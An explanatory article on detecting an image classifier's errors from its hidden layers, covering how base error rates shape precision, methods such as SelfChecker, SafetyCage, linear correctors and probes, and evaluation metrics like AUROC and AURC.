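# Detecting a classifier's errors from its hidden layers: precision, recall and the cost of false flags

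## What an error detector does, and why nobody can check it in use

An error detector is a model or rule that estimates whether another model's prediction is wrong. The other model is usually a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes (this mole is benign, this dog is a beagle). Some classifier mistakes in medicine or driving are serious, so engineers sometimes add a detector to flag predictions that are probably wrong. Many detectors use the classifier's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between the input and the answer. Researchers also call error detection "failure prediction" or "misclassification detection".

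An error detector can also flag correct predictions, and acting on those false flags can do damage. A detector that flags more predictions catches more errors but also raises more false flags. Choosing how readily it should flag requires a few definitions and one formula.

### A misread digit

Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021) give the example of a small neural network that classifies handwritten digits in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*. Its images come from MNIST, a standard collection in which each digit is a grid of 28 by 28 brightness values. The first hidden layer turns those values into new numbers, and each later hidden layer does the same to the output of the layer before it. The numbers a layer produces for one image are its activations, and together they form a vector that describes the image at that stage. These vectors get long in larger models. The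 last hidden layer of ViT-B/16, an image classifier that Shin and Kim (2026) study in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, produces 768 numbers per image.

The output layer turns the last hidden vector into one score per class, written z, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Suppose the score is 5 for "1", 3 for "6" and 0 for the other eight digits. Softmax then gives "1" a probability of 84% and "6" a probability of 11%. The classifier predicts "1", and its softmax confidence is 84%. Because the exponential grows fast, a modest gap between scores becomes a large gap between probabilities.

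In Xiao and colleagues' example, a network classifies an image of a 6 as a 1. In the first of its three convolutional layers, the activations most resemble those for training images of a 1, but in the second and third they most resemble those for a 6. A detector that compares each layer with the final answer would find that two of the three disagree with it and would correctly flag the prediction. The same network classifies a 3 correctly, although its third-layer activations look more like those for a 2. A detector that relied on the third layer alone would wrongly flag that prediction. A detector's accuracy therefore depends heavily on which layers it reads and how its builders train it.

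The simplest detector doesn't use the hidden layers and flags any prediction whose softmax confidence falls below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) made this the field's starting point in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They split test images into those a classifier got right and those it got wrong, then measured how well confidence separated the groups. A randomly chosen right prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 97% of the time on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100 (the last two are collections of small colour images with 10 and 100 classes), compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

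Confidence ranks predictions fairly well, but the values themselves are misleading. The wrong predictions had an average confidence of 86% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, and a digit classifier gave random noise a confidence of 91%. Ten years later, Shin and Kim still call softmax confidence the canonical baseline. They worry that deployed systems accept confident predictions automatically, so nobody notices a confident error.

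### No oracle in deployment

Hendrycks and Gimpel could separate the images that were classified correctly from those that weren't because every test image had a label. These labels serve as an oracle, a source that always shows whether a prediction is right. Builders of detectors rely on an oracle first to train the detector on examples of correct and wrong predictions, and then to measure how well it does on held-out data, labelled examples that the classifier did not train on.

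When a classifier is in use, nobody has the correct answers to check it against. A hospital that already knew the diagnosis would not need the classifier. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) show in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* that the probability a classifier gives to the true class separates right from wrong predictions much better than the highest probability does. But nobody knows the true class of a new image, so they train a network, ConfidNet, to estimate that probability from hidden activations. Every error detector similarly uses an estimate in place of something unknown.

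*Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) contrasts its method with earlier "oracle-guided" methods, which assume knowledge of which predictions are wrong. Oracle-guided methods correct only those predictions, so they can never make a right one wrong. The paper's own method has to estimate which predictions are wrong from the classifier's output probabilities, and it applies some corrections to predictions that were already right.

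The detector's own mistakes are also invisible at the time. Without labels, an operator can count the flags but can't tell a false flag from a justified one, or a missed error from a correct prediction that passed. Someone who reviews the flagged cases may discover the false flags, but nobody reviews the unflagged cases, where the missed errors are. The operator has to rely on the rates from testing, which carry over only if the new inputs resemble the old ones. Xiao and colleagues state the assumption that the training and validation data for their detector, SelfChecker, come from a distribution similar to that of the inputs in deployment.

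A system can do three things with a flag:

- It can overwrite the prediction, as Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates do when they switch some flagged diagnoses from benign to malignant or the reverse.
- It can abstain and give no answer, like the robot imagined by Totakura and Chakraborty (2026) in *MetaErr*, which discards video frames that its classifier has probably got wrong.
- It can send the case to a person, for example a doctor who makes the diagnosis instead.

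In the first case, a false flag can turn a correct prediction into an error. In the last two, it wastes a frame or a doctor's time.

### The four outcomes

Each prediction is right or wrong, and the detector flags it or does not. A wrong prediction counts as a "positive" because the detector is meant to find errors.

| | Prediction is wrong | Prediction is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Flag** | True positive: a caught error | False positive: a false flag |
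| **No flag** | False negative: a missed error | True negative: a correct prediction left alone |

These counts give four rates. The *base error rate* is the share of the classifier's predictions that are wrong. *Recall*, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of wrong predictions that the detector flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of correct predictions that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong.

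The false-positive rate is easily confused with the share of flags that are false. The false-positive rate is the number of false flags divided by the number of correct predictions the classifier makes, which is usually very large. Dividing false flags by all flags instead gives the share that are false, which equals one minus precision. A detector can therefore have a tiny false-positive rate even when most of its flags are false.

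### Precision depends on the classifier

Write *e* for the base error rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate. Out of all predictions, a share *e* is wrong and the detector flags a fraction *r* of those, which gives *r × e* caught errors. A share *1 − e* is right and the detector flags a fraction *f* of those, which gives *f × (1 − e)* false flags. Precision is the caught errors divided by all the flags:

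precision = (r × e) / [r × e + f × (1 − e)]

If a detector with a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 2% checks 10,000 predictions from a classifier that is wrong 20% of the time, it flags 1,200 of the 2,000 wrong predictions and 160 of the 8,000 right ones. Its precision is about 88%, since 1,200 of its 1,360 flags are correct.

A detector with the same two rates has lower precision if the classifier is wrong only 2% of the time. Out of 10,000 predictions, 200 are wrong and 9,800 are right. The detector flags 120 of the wrong ones and 196 of the right ones, so its precision falls to 120 out of 316, or about 38%. Most of its flags are now false, even though it is just as good at telling right predictions from wrong ones as it was before.

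The formula is easier to use in the form of odds:

caught errors per false flag = (r / f) × (e / (1 − e))

The first factor describes the detector and the second describes the classifier. In the example, r / f is 30, so caught errors outnumber false flags only if the classifier makes more than one error per 30 correct predictions, which is an error rate above about 3.2%. Improving the classifier therefore makes each flag less likely to be correct, unless the detector improves too.

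These rates are realistic. Across ten combinations of image collection and classifier, Xiao and colleagues report an average recall of 60.56% for SelfChecker and an average false-positive rate of 2.04%. Three of the ten show how loosely precision can be related to the false-positive rate. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to their figures.

| Classifier and images | Base error rate | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
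|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 19.55% | 61.89% | 2.04% | 88% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 33.21% | 84.22% | 6.57% | 86% |
| ConvNet, MNIST | 0.64% | 62.50% | 0.23% | 64% |

The MNIST detector almost never flags a correct prediction, and its false-positive rate is the lowest of the three detectors. It also has the lowest precision, because the classifier makes so few errors on MNIST. A low false-positive rate alone therefore doesn't show that a detector's flags are reliable.

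### Papers that count the other way round

Some papers treat a correct prediction as the positive case. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) defines a true positive as a correct prediction that the system accepts. Its false-positive rate is therefore the share of wrong predictions that the system accepts, which is one minus recall in this report's terms. Totakura and Chakraborty likewise label correct predictions 1 and wrong ones 0 when they train their error predictor.

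Precision depends heavily on whether errors or correct predictions count as the positives. In the example with a 2% error rate, the detector leaves 9,684 predictions unflagged, and 9,604 of them are right. With correct predictions as the positives, its precision is therefore 99%, up from 38% with errors as the positives. That is only slightly better than the 98% from accepting every prediction without a detector. Jaeger and colleagues also note that correct predictions usually far outnumber wrong ones in the literature, which raises the score.

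Many papers report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all thresholds, but this figure also depends on how common the positive class is. Hendrycks and Gimpel got 100% for a softmax detector on MNIST when they treated correct predictions as positive, and 48% for the same detector when they treated errors as positive. Random scores would have given 98% and 1.7%.

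ConfidNet's scores depend heavily on whether errors or correct predictions count as positive. On MNIST, it raises the area under the precision-recall curve from the softmax baseline's 37.70% to 57.37% when errors are positive, but only from 99.94% to 99.95% when correct predictions are. Corbière and colleagues report both versions and say that they focus mainly on the one with errors as positive. A longer paper on the method, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), reports only that version. Xiao and colleagues are therefore only partly right when they say that their ConfidNet figures differ from the original ones because the original paper treats correct predictions as positive.

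Even if two papers both count errors as positive, their scores may not be comparable, because this version of the score rises with the base error rate. Jaeger and colleagues observe that it is typically highest at the start of a classifier's training, when the classifier makes the most errors.

### Two neighbouring problems

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs that come from a different source than the training data, whereas an error detector looks for wrong answers. A classifier trained only on photographs can mislabel an ordinary photograph of a cat and correctly label a cartoon cat. Jaeger and colleagues complain that much research on out-of-distribution detection is presented as catching a classifier's failures but tests something else. Under the usual test, a method even scores better for not flagging a familiar-looking input that the classifier got wrong.

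Part of the confusion is that the same scores are used for both purposes, as *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes, though they do not work equally well for both. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one or the other, because it never had to learn what sets airplanes apart. In one experiment, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard measure of distance between hidden-layer vectors distinguished the dogs from the training classes barely better than chance.

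A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy; for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be right. An error detector instead needs wrong predictions to get lower scores than right ones. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence for every input is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding errors. Halving every score of a good detector would ruin its calibration but keep the ranking, so the detector would flag the same predictions if the threshold were also halved.

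Calibration and error detection are not always separate in practice, because recalibrating a classifier changes the probabilities that some detectors take as input. *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (2023) cites earlier work in which calibration made little difference to finding errors, then tests its effect on several detectors. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, calibration greatly improved a detector called Doctor but hardly affected the performance of the paper's own method.

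## Training a detector on hidden layers

An error detector learns from predictions known to be right or wrong. To collect them, its builders run the trained classifier on labelled inputs, save the activations for each input, and mark the prediction 1 if it differs from the label and 0 if it matches. Few of the predictions are wrong, and the main ways of building a detector differ largely in how they deal with that shortage.

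### Finding enough errors

A classifier makes few errors, and sometimes none, on the data it was trained on, so that data is a poor source of examples for a detector, even though it is large and already labelled. In *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems*, Gorban, Burton and colleagues (2016) trained a pedestrian-recognition network on 489,000 images. The network ended up classifying every image correctly, which left no errors for a detector to learn from.

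A classifier's activations on its training examples can also mislead a detector, because training adjusts the weights to fit those examples and the classifier handles them better than new ones. Johnsen and Remonato warn in *SafetyCage* that this overfitting leads to exaggerated confidence on the training data. A detector that learns from such data may flag new images simply because they are new. Xiao and colleagues attribute ConfidNet's limited performance in their tests to overfitting, because it trains on the classifier's training set, where few predictions are wrong.

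Held-out data avoids both problems because the classifier processes it like any new input, but this approach takes many labels. If a classifier is wrong 5% of the time, 1,000 held-out cases yield only 50 errors. Suppose the builders set aside half of those errors to test the detector. If it catches 15 of the 25, its measured recall is 60%, but its true recall could easily be anywhere from 40% to 80%. With ten classes, the 25 errors left for training come to two or three per class. Collecting 1,000 errors would take 20,000 labelled cases, or 100,000 if the classifier were wrong only 1% of the time. So a more accurate classifier makes a detector harder to train, as well as making each flag less likely to be correct.

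If labeled examples are too scarce to set some aside for the detector, builders can use cross-fitting. They split the training data into, say, five parts and train five classifiers, each on four of the parts. Each classifier then predicts the labels of the part it did not train on. This gives every example a held-out prediction, so 10,000 training examples at a 5% error rate yield about 500 errors for training the detector.

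Cross-fitting requires five extra training runs, and it creates a problem when the detector uses hidden layers. Separately trained networks arrange their neurons differently, so the twelfth activation in one does not correspond to the twelfth in another. A single probe can't learn from all five sets of activations unless the networks share their hidden layers, as they do when developers freeze a pretrained network and retrain only its output layer. Scores that mean the same thing in every network, such as softmax confidence, don't have this problem.

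### SelfChecker: comparing each layer with the answer

SelfChecker, the 2021 system that Xiao and colleagues built, needs relatively few errors because most of its training consists of learning what each class normally looks like in each layer. It does this with kernel density estimation. For one class and one layer, it takes the activations of the *m* training images of that class, places a small bell curve on each, and averages the curves:

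f(x) = [K((x − x_1)/h) + … + K((x − x_m)/h)] / (m × h)

This formula is for a single number; activation vectors need bell curves in many dimensions. K is the bell curve and *h* is its width. The estimate f(x) is high where many training images of the class lie close to x. If *h* is too small, the estimate has a spike at every training image, and if it is too large, the estimate is nearly flat. To keep the vectors short, SelfChecker averages the values within each channel of a convolutional layer and drops neurons that hardly vary. A 16-layer network with 100 classes needs 1,600 of these estimates.

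For a new image, SelfChecker computes the density of every class in a given layer. The class with the highest density is that layer's inferred class. It then works out the share of layers that support the classifier's prediction:

δ = (selected layers whose inferred class equals the prediction) / (all selected layers)

If δ is below one half, SelfChecker provisionally flags the prediction. With all three convolutional layers selected, δ is 1/3 for the misread 6 described earlier, so SelfChecker flags it. The correctly read 3 has a δ of 2/3 and passes.

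Some layers are misleading, and which ones depends on the class. SelfChecker therefore selects layers separately for each predicted class, and this is the step that needs labelled errors. It tries every possible combination of layers on held-out images (65,535 combinations for a 16-layer network, over a million for 20 layers) and keeps the one with the highest F1 score:

F1 = 2 × caught errors / (2 × caught errors + false flags + missed errors)

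F1 treats a false flag and a missed error as equally bad, which may not suit the application. The search for the best combination of layers can also overfit. The smaller MNIST classifier in the paper is wrong 0.64% of the time, so its 10,000 held-out images probably contain about 64 errors, or about six per class. Six errors are too few to choose reliably among the 255 combinations of its eight layers. The published results come from separate test images, so they already reflect any harm from overfitting.

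Xiao and colleagues tested how much the search helps on VGG-16, a 16-layer network, using FMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes in ten classes. The network misclassified 625 of the 10,000 test images. The precision column is calculated from their counts.

| Layers used | Caught errors | False flags | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 280 | 482 | 44.8% | 5.1% | 37% |
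| All layers | 209 | 230 | 33.4% | 2.5% | 48% |
| Selected by search | 317 | 329 | 50.7% | 3.5% | 49% |

A detector trained on selected layers caught 108 more errors than one trained on all the layers, at about the same precision. Even with the best selection, about half the flags were false.

A second check removes many of these false flags. SelfChecker uses another set of layers to estimate the image's most likely class, and withdraws the flag if that class matches the classifier's original prediction. If the classes differ, SelfChecker can offer its own as a replacement prediction. The check can also add a flag that the first vote missed. With ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, on FMNIST, the second check cut false flags from 323 to 91, while caught errors fell only from 402 to 376. Precision rose from 55% to 81%, and recall fell from 55% to 52%. On the harder CIFAR-100 images, the false-positive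 rate of the same network's detector fell from 13.4% to 7.1%, and recall fell from 84% to 81%. Whoever acts on the flags would nearly always want this trade, because on FMNIST the check removed about nine false flags for every caught error it lost.

With both steps in place, SelfChecker had an average recall of 60.56% and an average false-positive rate of 2.04%. Dissector, a rival that trains extra sub-models on the internal layers, had almost the same average recall (60.13%) but an average false-positive rate of 7.7%, so SelfChecker's advantage over it is almost entirely that it raises fewer false flags. ConfidNet averaged 54.30% recall and a 4.0% false-positive rate. SelfChecker's recall ranged from 42% for one FMNIST classifier to 84% for a CIFAR-100 classifier.

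False flags are a bigger problem when errors are very rare. Xiao and colleagues adapted SelfChecker to networks that steer a car, counting badly wrong steering angles as errors. For one network, DAVE-2, SelfChecker caught 201 of 203 errors with a false-positive rate of 9.4%. Its F1 score of 49.88% implies that only about one flag in three was correct.

SelfChecker is also slow. It took 35 milliseconds per image on average, compared with about one for ConfidNet, because kernel density estimation compares each new vector with the stored training vectors. In the driving tests, a check took over 60 milliseconds, which Xiao and colleagues concede is too slow for real-time use. They suggest computing the classes in parallel to speed it up.

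A follow-up by Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment*, describes SelfChecker++, which aims to handle inputs unlike the training data. When an input triggers an alarm, a generative network produces a similar image that fits the training data better, and the classifier runs again on that image. SelfChecker++ detects about 70% of adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered slightly to fool the classifier. On ordinary test images, its average recall is 63.10%, a little higher than SelfChecker's, but its average false-positive rate is 5.77%, nearly three times as high. The comparison is rough because the averages for the two systems cover slightly different sets of classifiers. SelfChecker looks like the better choice for someone who expects ordinary inputs and worries about false flags.

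### A cheaper density, and what it loses

Johnsen and Remonato's SafetyCage replaces the thousands of bell curves with a single one per class. It takes the training images that the classifier got right and computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of their values in a layer, just before the activation function. The covariance matrix records how much each value varies and how the values vary together. For a new input with values z, SafetyCage measures the Mahalanobis distance from the predicted class:

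U = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

This is a squared distance that gives more weight to deviations in directions where the class varies little. If U is unusually large for that class, SafetyCage flags the prediction. It needs labelled errors only to choose the cut-off. It runs much faster than a kernel density estimate because it stores only one mean and one matrix per class and layer.

SafetyCage's results are much weaker. It caught 117 of the 196 errors that a small classifier made on 10,000 MNIST test images, but raised 526 false flags, giving a recall of 60% and a precision of 18%. SelfChecker's rates for a somewhat more accurate MNIST classifier imply 84 caught errors and 31 false flags. Johnsen and Remonato suspect that the true distribution of the values is far from a bell curve, or that the values for right and wrong predictions of the same class overlap.

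The overlap was clearer when the same small network was trained on CIFAR-10, where it was right only 49% of the time and SafetyCage did about as well as random guessing. A method that looks for unusual activations assumes that correct predictions cluster together and wrong ones fall outside the cluster. If the classifier hasn't learned to separate the classes, there is no such cluster. Detectors of this kind therefore suit fairly good classifiers, whose errors are too scarce for most other methods.

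### Linear correctors

Gorban, Burton and colleagues built detectors from a few errors, or even a single one. They wanted to repair "legacy" systems, which are already in use and expensive to retrain. Their corrector leaves the system unchanged and adds a linear test on its activations, equivalent to one artificial neuron.

Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues (2018), in *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants*, give the recipe:

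1. Subtract the average activation vector from every vector.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the directions in which the data vary most, and drop those in which they hardly vary.
3. Rescale the remaining directions so that the data vary equally in all of them. This is called whitening.
4. For a known error with vector x, flag any new input with vector y if (x, y) > α (x, x).

Here (x, y) is the inner product, found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. The threshold α lies between 0 and 1. The test asks whether y points far enough in the direction of x, and with α at 0.8, "far enough" means at least 80% of the way to the known error. For several errors at once, the 2016 paper uses Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard formula that gives the direction separating two groups:

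w = (Σ_errors + Σ_correct)⁻¹ (μ_errors − μ_correct)

The corrector projects each new vector onto w and flags the vector if its projection is at least as large as the smallest projection among the known errors.

It may seem unlikely that a flat boundary could cut one error away from thousands of correct predictions without catching any of them. In two or three dimensions it usually can't. In high dimensions it nearly always can, and Gorban and colleagues prove this with what they call stochastic separation theorems. Suppose that one error and M correct cases are random points spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. For any ε between 0 and 1, the probability that a flat boundary separates the error from all the others is at least

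[1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] × [1 − ρⁿ/2]ᴹ, where ρ = √(1 − (1 − ε)²)

The first bracket is the probability that the error lies within a distance ε of the ball's surface. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. In 50 dimensions, an inner ball with 80% of the radius contains about 0.001% of the volume. A boundary at right angles to the line from the centre to the error, at a distance 1 − ε from the centre, cuts off a cap that contains the error and at most ρⁿ/2 of the ball's volume. The second bracket is the probability that all M other points miss this cap.

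With 50 dimensions and ε at 0.2, ρ is 0.6 and each correct case has at most about a four-in-a-trillion chance of landing in the cap. Even with a billion correct cases, the boundary separates the error from all of them with a probability of at least about 99.6%. For 10,000 points, the guaranteed probability rises with the dimension, from 4% in five dimensions to 41% in ten, 95% in twenty and 99.8% in thirty.

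Real activations do not fill a ball evenly, and the 2018 paper relaxes that assumption. Its first theorem allows any distribution in the ball whose density stays below C/rⁿ times the uniform density, for some constants C and r. A random point is then separable from a set of other points, which need not be random, with probability above 1 − θ if the set has fewer than θ(2rα)ⁿ/C members. The theorem requires 2rα to exceed 1, so this limit grows exponentially with the dimension n.

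The relevant dimension is the number of directions in which the data vary substantially, which can be far smaller than the length of the vector. The pedestrian network's layer produces 4,096 numbers, but only 13 directions were important by one standard test and 45 by another. Strong clustering also weakens the result, so Gorban and colleagues advise building separate correctors for each cluster when it occurs.

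The theorems show that a builder can usually remove a known error without changing the correct predictions already recorded. But they apply to any point, so one could just as easily separate a randomly chosen correct prediction from the rest. Perfectly separating the known errors therefore doesn't show that errors have anything in common, or that the corrector will catch new ones.

The experiments support this. The pedestrian network reports whether crops from video frames contain a pedestrian. The corrector reads the network's second-to-last fully connected layer and runs only on crops where the network reports a pedestrian. An error here is a report of a pedestrian who isn't there, and a false flag removes a correct report. Correctors built with Fisher's formula each removed a single known error without losing any of 114,000 correct reports. One corrector could also remove 25 errors at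 once with no losses, as long as it used more than 87 principal components. A cruder version without the whitening lost about 2% of the correct reports.

Gorban and colleagues had mixed results on new videos. They trained a new corrector for each one, this time with a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two groups. In one video, the corrector removed all 31 false reports and only one of 490 correct ones. In another, it removed all nine false reports but also 118 of 4,288 correct ones. The second corrector's false-positive rate was only 2.8%, but its precision was 7% because the network had made so few errors. It replaced nine errors with 118 new ones, so in our terms the system became worse. Correctors built with Fisher's formula removed more false reports from a third video than they had trained on, which suggests some learning beyond the known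 errors. But neighbouring video frames look much alike, so this is weak evidence about new scenes.

A linear corrector takes almost no computation to run. It is also quick to train, because Fisher's formula requires one pass through the data and one matrix inversion, whereas the time to train a support vector machine grows with at least the square of the number of examples. When new errors turn up, builders can add another corrector after the first.

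The pedestrian corrector can't detect pedestrians that the network missed, because it never receives those crops. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) addresses these silent failures with a monitor that uses an object detector's internal representations and treats missed pedestrians or workers as anomalies.

### Probes trained on many errors

If enough labelled errors are available, the most direct approach is to train a probe to tell wrong predictions from right ones. A linear probe gives each activation a weight and adds up the results:

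s = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + … + w_n h_n + b

The probe computes a score s = w·h + b, where h holds the activations and training sets the weights w and the constant b. It flags a prediction if s is above a threshold. A logistic probe turns s into an estimated probability of error, 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). A linear corrector has the same form, but a probe's builders train it on many errors and test it on errors that were not in the training data.

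Wu, Michel and Briot (2019), in *Leveraging Model Interpretability and Stability to increase Model Robustness*, used a small neural network as the probe, with two layers of 200 units each. Instead of raw activations, its inputs are conductances, which measure how much each part of a hidden layer contributed to the score of the predicted class. To compute them, the method fades the image in from black in ten steps. At each step k, it multiplies the change in a unit's activation by the effect of that unit on the class score, and then adds up the products:

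conductance of unit y = Σ_k (∂score/∂y at step k) × (y at step k − y at step k−1)

The conductances of the neurons in a layer add up to approximately the difference between the class score for the image and the score for a black image, so each conductance measures how much its neuron contributes to that difference.

One example shows why hidden layers might help detect errors. A network classified a picture of an orange as a matchstick with a softmax confidence of 99.1%, compared with 99.9% for a real matchstick. But the channel that contributed most to correct matchstick predictions had an average conductance of 1.62 for those predictions and 0.25 for wrong ones. A few channels supplied most of the score for the real matchstick, while many channels each supplied a little for the orange.

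Wu and colleagues found that the last convolutional layer alone worked at least as well as several layers. On one of two subsets of ImageNet, their probe reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.941. AUROC is the share of pairs, each made up of one correct and one incorrect classification, that a detector ranks correctly, and guessing scores 0.5. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the same measure for softmax confidence.

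The probe may perform worse in practice. It was trained on the classifier's own training images, where errors were unusually rare. On the 50-class subset, the classifier was wrong on 2.2% of training images but 7% of test images. The 0.941 comes from validation images, which were also part of ImageNet's original training set. The classifier started from a network that had probably already been trained on these images, and it was wrong on only 1.9% of them in the 50-class subset. Conductance also takes a lot of computation, since each image needs ten passes through the network, with a gradient calculation each time.

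Precision also depends on the threshold, which Wu and colleagues set so that the probe correctly identified about the same share of wrong predictions as of right ones. If both shares were 90% and the classifier were wrong 7% of the time, precision would be only 40%.

In *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, Gorbett and Blanchard (2020) trained a simpler detector, a linear support vector machine, on the activations of the last hidden layer and the softmax probabilities, sorted from highest to lowest. After sorting, the first probability is always the classifier's confidence in its prediction. For their CIFAR-10 classifier, the inputs were 2,048 activations and 10 probabilities. The classifier has already computed these inputs, and the detector needs only one multiplication for each, so it adds practically no running time.

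The researchers trained separate probes for several kinds of bad input. For ordinary misclassified images, the probe was barely better than softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 (an AUROC of 0.939 compared with 0.930) and worse on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes (0.847 compared with 0.860). The paper reports margins of error below 0.01, so the gain on CIFAR-10 may be due to chance. The probe did better on the full ImageNet, where catching 95% of the errors meant flagging 39.5% of correct predictions, compared with 50.6% for softmax confidence.

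Even that improvement leaves many false flags. Gorbett and Blanchard used equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, so a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 39.5% give a precision of 71%. If the classifier were wrong 5% of the time, the same rates would give a precision of 11%. Balancing the data makes sense for training, because a probe trained on mostly correct predictions can score well by never flagging anything. For testing, builders should use data with the classifier's real error rate or recalculate precision using that rate.

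The CIFAR-10 probe also shows how easily a detector can overfit. The classifier got only 475 test images wrong, so a balanced set has 950 examples, fewer than half the probe's 2,058 inputs. With that many inputs, a flat boundary can generally separate 950 points perfectly even if their labels are random, so perfect accuracy on the training examples would not show that the probe can detect errors. Gorbett and Blanchard guarded against this with five-fold cross-validation, in which they trained the probe five times on four fifths of the examples and tested it on a different remaining fifth each time. Much higher accuracy on the training examples than on the test examples is the usual sign of overfitting.

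An old rule of thumb in statistics is to have about ten cases of the rarer outcome per weight, so 50 errors would allow a probe with only five weights. Penalizing large weights can make it possible to use more, but with so few errors it would be better to compress the activations to a few principal components and add softmax confidence as another input than to train on thousands of raw activations. Fifty errors are also far too few to train a separate probe for each class.

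When natural errors are scarce, an unlimited number of artificial ones can be made by blurring images or adding noise until the classifier gets them wrong. Gorbett and Blanchard trained a probe on corrupted images, images from another collection and adversarial examples, then tested it on ordinary misclassified images. It reached an AUROC of 0.863, well above guessing but below the 0.930 of softmax confidence, which needs no training. Artificial errors evidently differ from natural ones in the network's hidden layers.

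The probe's best result also depends on artificial errors. Gorbett and Blanchard kept only images that the classifier had labelled with more than 99.999% confidence. On these, softmax confidence was almost useless, with an AUROC of 0.513, while the probe reached 0.922. But the errors came from corrupted, adversarial and unfamiliar images as well as ordinary ones. A probe on hidden layers can therefore detect some very confident errors, but this test did not measure how many of them were mistakes on ordinary images.

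Not all of the more recent detectors use the classifier's hidden layers. In MetaErr, Totakura and Chakraborty instead train a separate network on a record of which predictions the classifier got right and wrong on a "probe set", so their method also works when the hidden layers are inaccessible. They had not yet tried it on vision transformers, which many current image classifiers use.

*SPARDACUS SafetyCage* (Johnsen, Remonato and colleagues, 2025) returns to hidden layers and fixes one weakness of the original SafetyCage, which modelled only correct predictions. For each class and layer, the new version records the activations of correct and wrong predictions separately, finds the direction in which the two groups differ most, and tests which group a new prediction resembles. It therefore again needs labelled errors in every class. It performed about as well as two leading methods, but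 the output layer was the most useful for finding errors, and adding earlier layers did not necessarily help.

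## Do hidden layers reveal more than the classifier's own confidence?

Every prediction already comes with a softmax confidence score, so a detector that uses hidden layers is worth building only if it finds errors that confidence misses. In most careful comparisons, it finds few such errors. Distances between hidden-layer vectors usually detect errors less well than confidence does, and CANARY, a 2026 method that combines the two, improves on confidence only slightly. Some papers report larger gains, but some of those gains disappear in fair comparisons.

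### How to compare two detectors

Suppose a classifier gets two of ten predictions wrong, and two detectors rank the ten from most to least trustworthy. Detector A ranks the errors fifth and tenth, and detector B ranks them seventh and eighth. If A flags only the lowest-ranked prediction, its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%. If B flags the four lowest-ranked predictions, its precision is 50% and its recall is 100%.

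These figures don't show which detector is better, because they come from different points on the two rankings. At a recall of 50%, B's precision is 33%, so A is better there. At a recall of 100%, A's precision is 33%, and B is better. A fair comparison fixes either the recall, as here, or the number of flags, or it scores the whole ranking.

AUROC measures the quality of a detector's whole ranking. The example has 16 pairs of a right and a wrong prediction, and both detectors order 12 of them correctly, so each has an AUROC of 0.75.

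The risk-coverage curve looks at the predictions that the detector leaves alone. Coverage is the share of predictions it does not flag, and selective risk is the share of those that are wrong. At 50% coverage, A leaves one error among five predictions, a risk of 20%, while B leaves none. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average of the selective risk R over every possible number of unflagged predictions:

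AURC = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_N) / N

A lower AURC is better, but even a perfect detector can't reach zero, because all the classifier's errors remain at full coverage. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) therefore subtracts the AURC of a perfect detector, which is about e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e) for a large test set and a base error rate *e*. The difference is the excess area, or e-AURC.

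| | Detector A | Detector B | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places of the two errors | 5 and 10 | 7 and 8 | 9 and 10 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| AURC | 0.095 | 0.082 | 0.031 |
| e-AURC | 0.063 | 0.050 | 0 |
| AUGRC | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.030 |

B scores better on AURC because AURC gives very heavy weight to errors near the top of the ranking. An error in first place counts towards the risk at every coverage, including those where only one or two predictions remain. In a list of ten, it adds 3.5 times as much to AURC as an error in fifth place.

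Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to this weighting. They show that AURC can improve even when the classifier becomes less accurate and the detector's AUROC falls. In a test on CIFAR-10, a handful of very confident errors decided which of two methods had the better AURC, and many of those images were ambiguous or had the wrong label. Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the unflagged errors by all predictions instead of by the unflagged ones, and then averages over coverage in the same way. It is the average share of predictions that are both wrong and unflagged. For a large test set:

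AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × e × (1 − e) + e²/2

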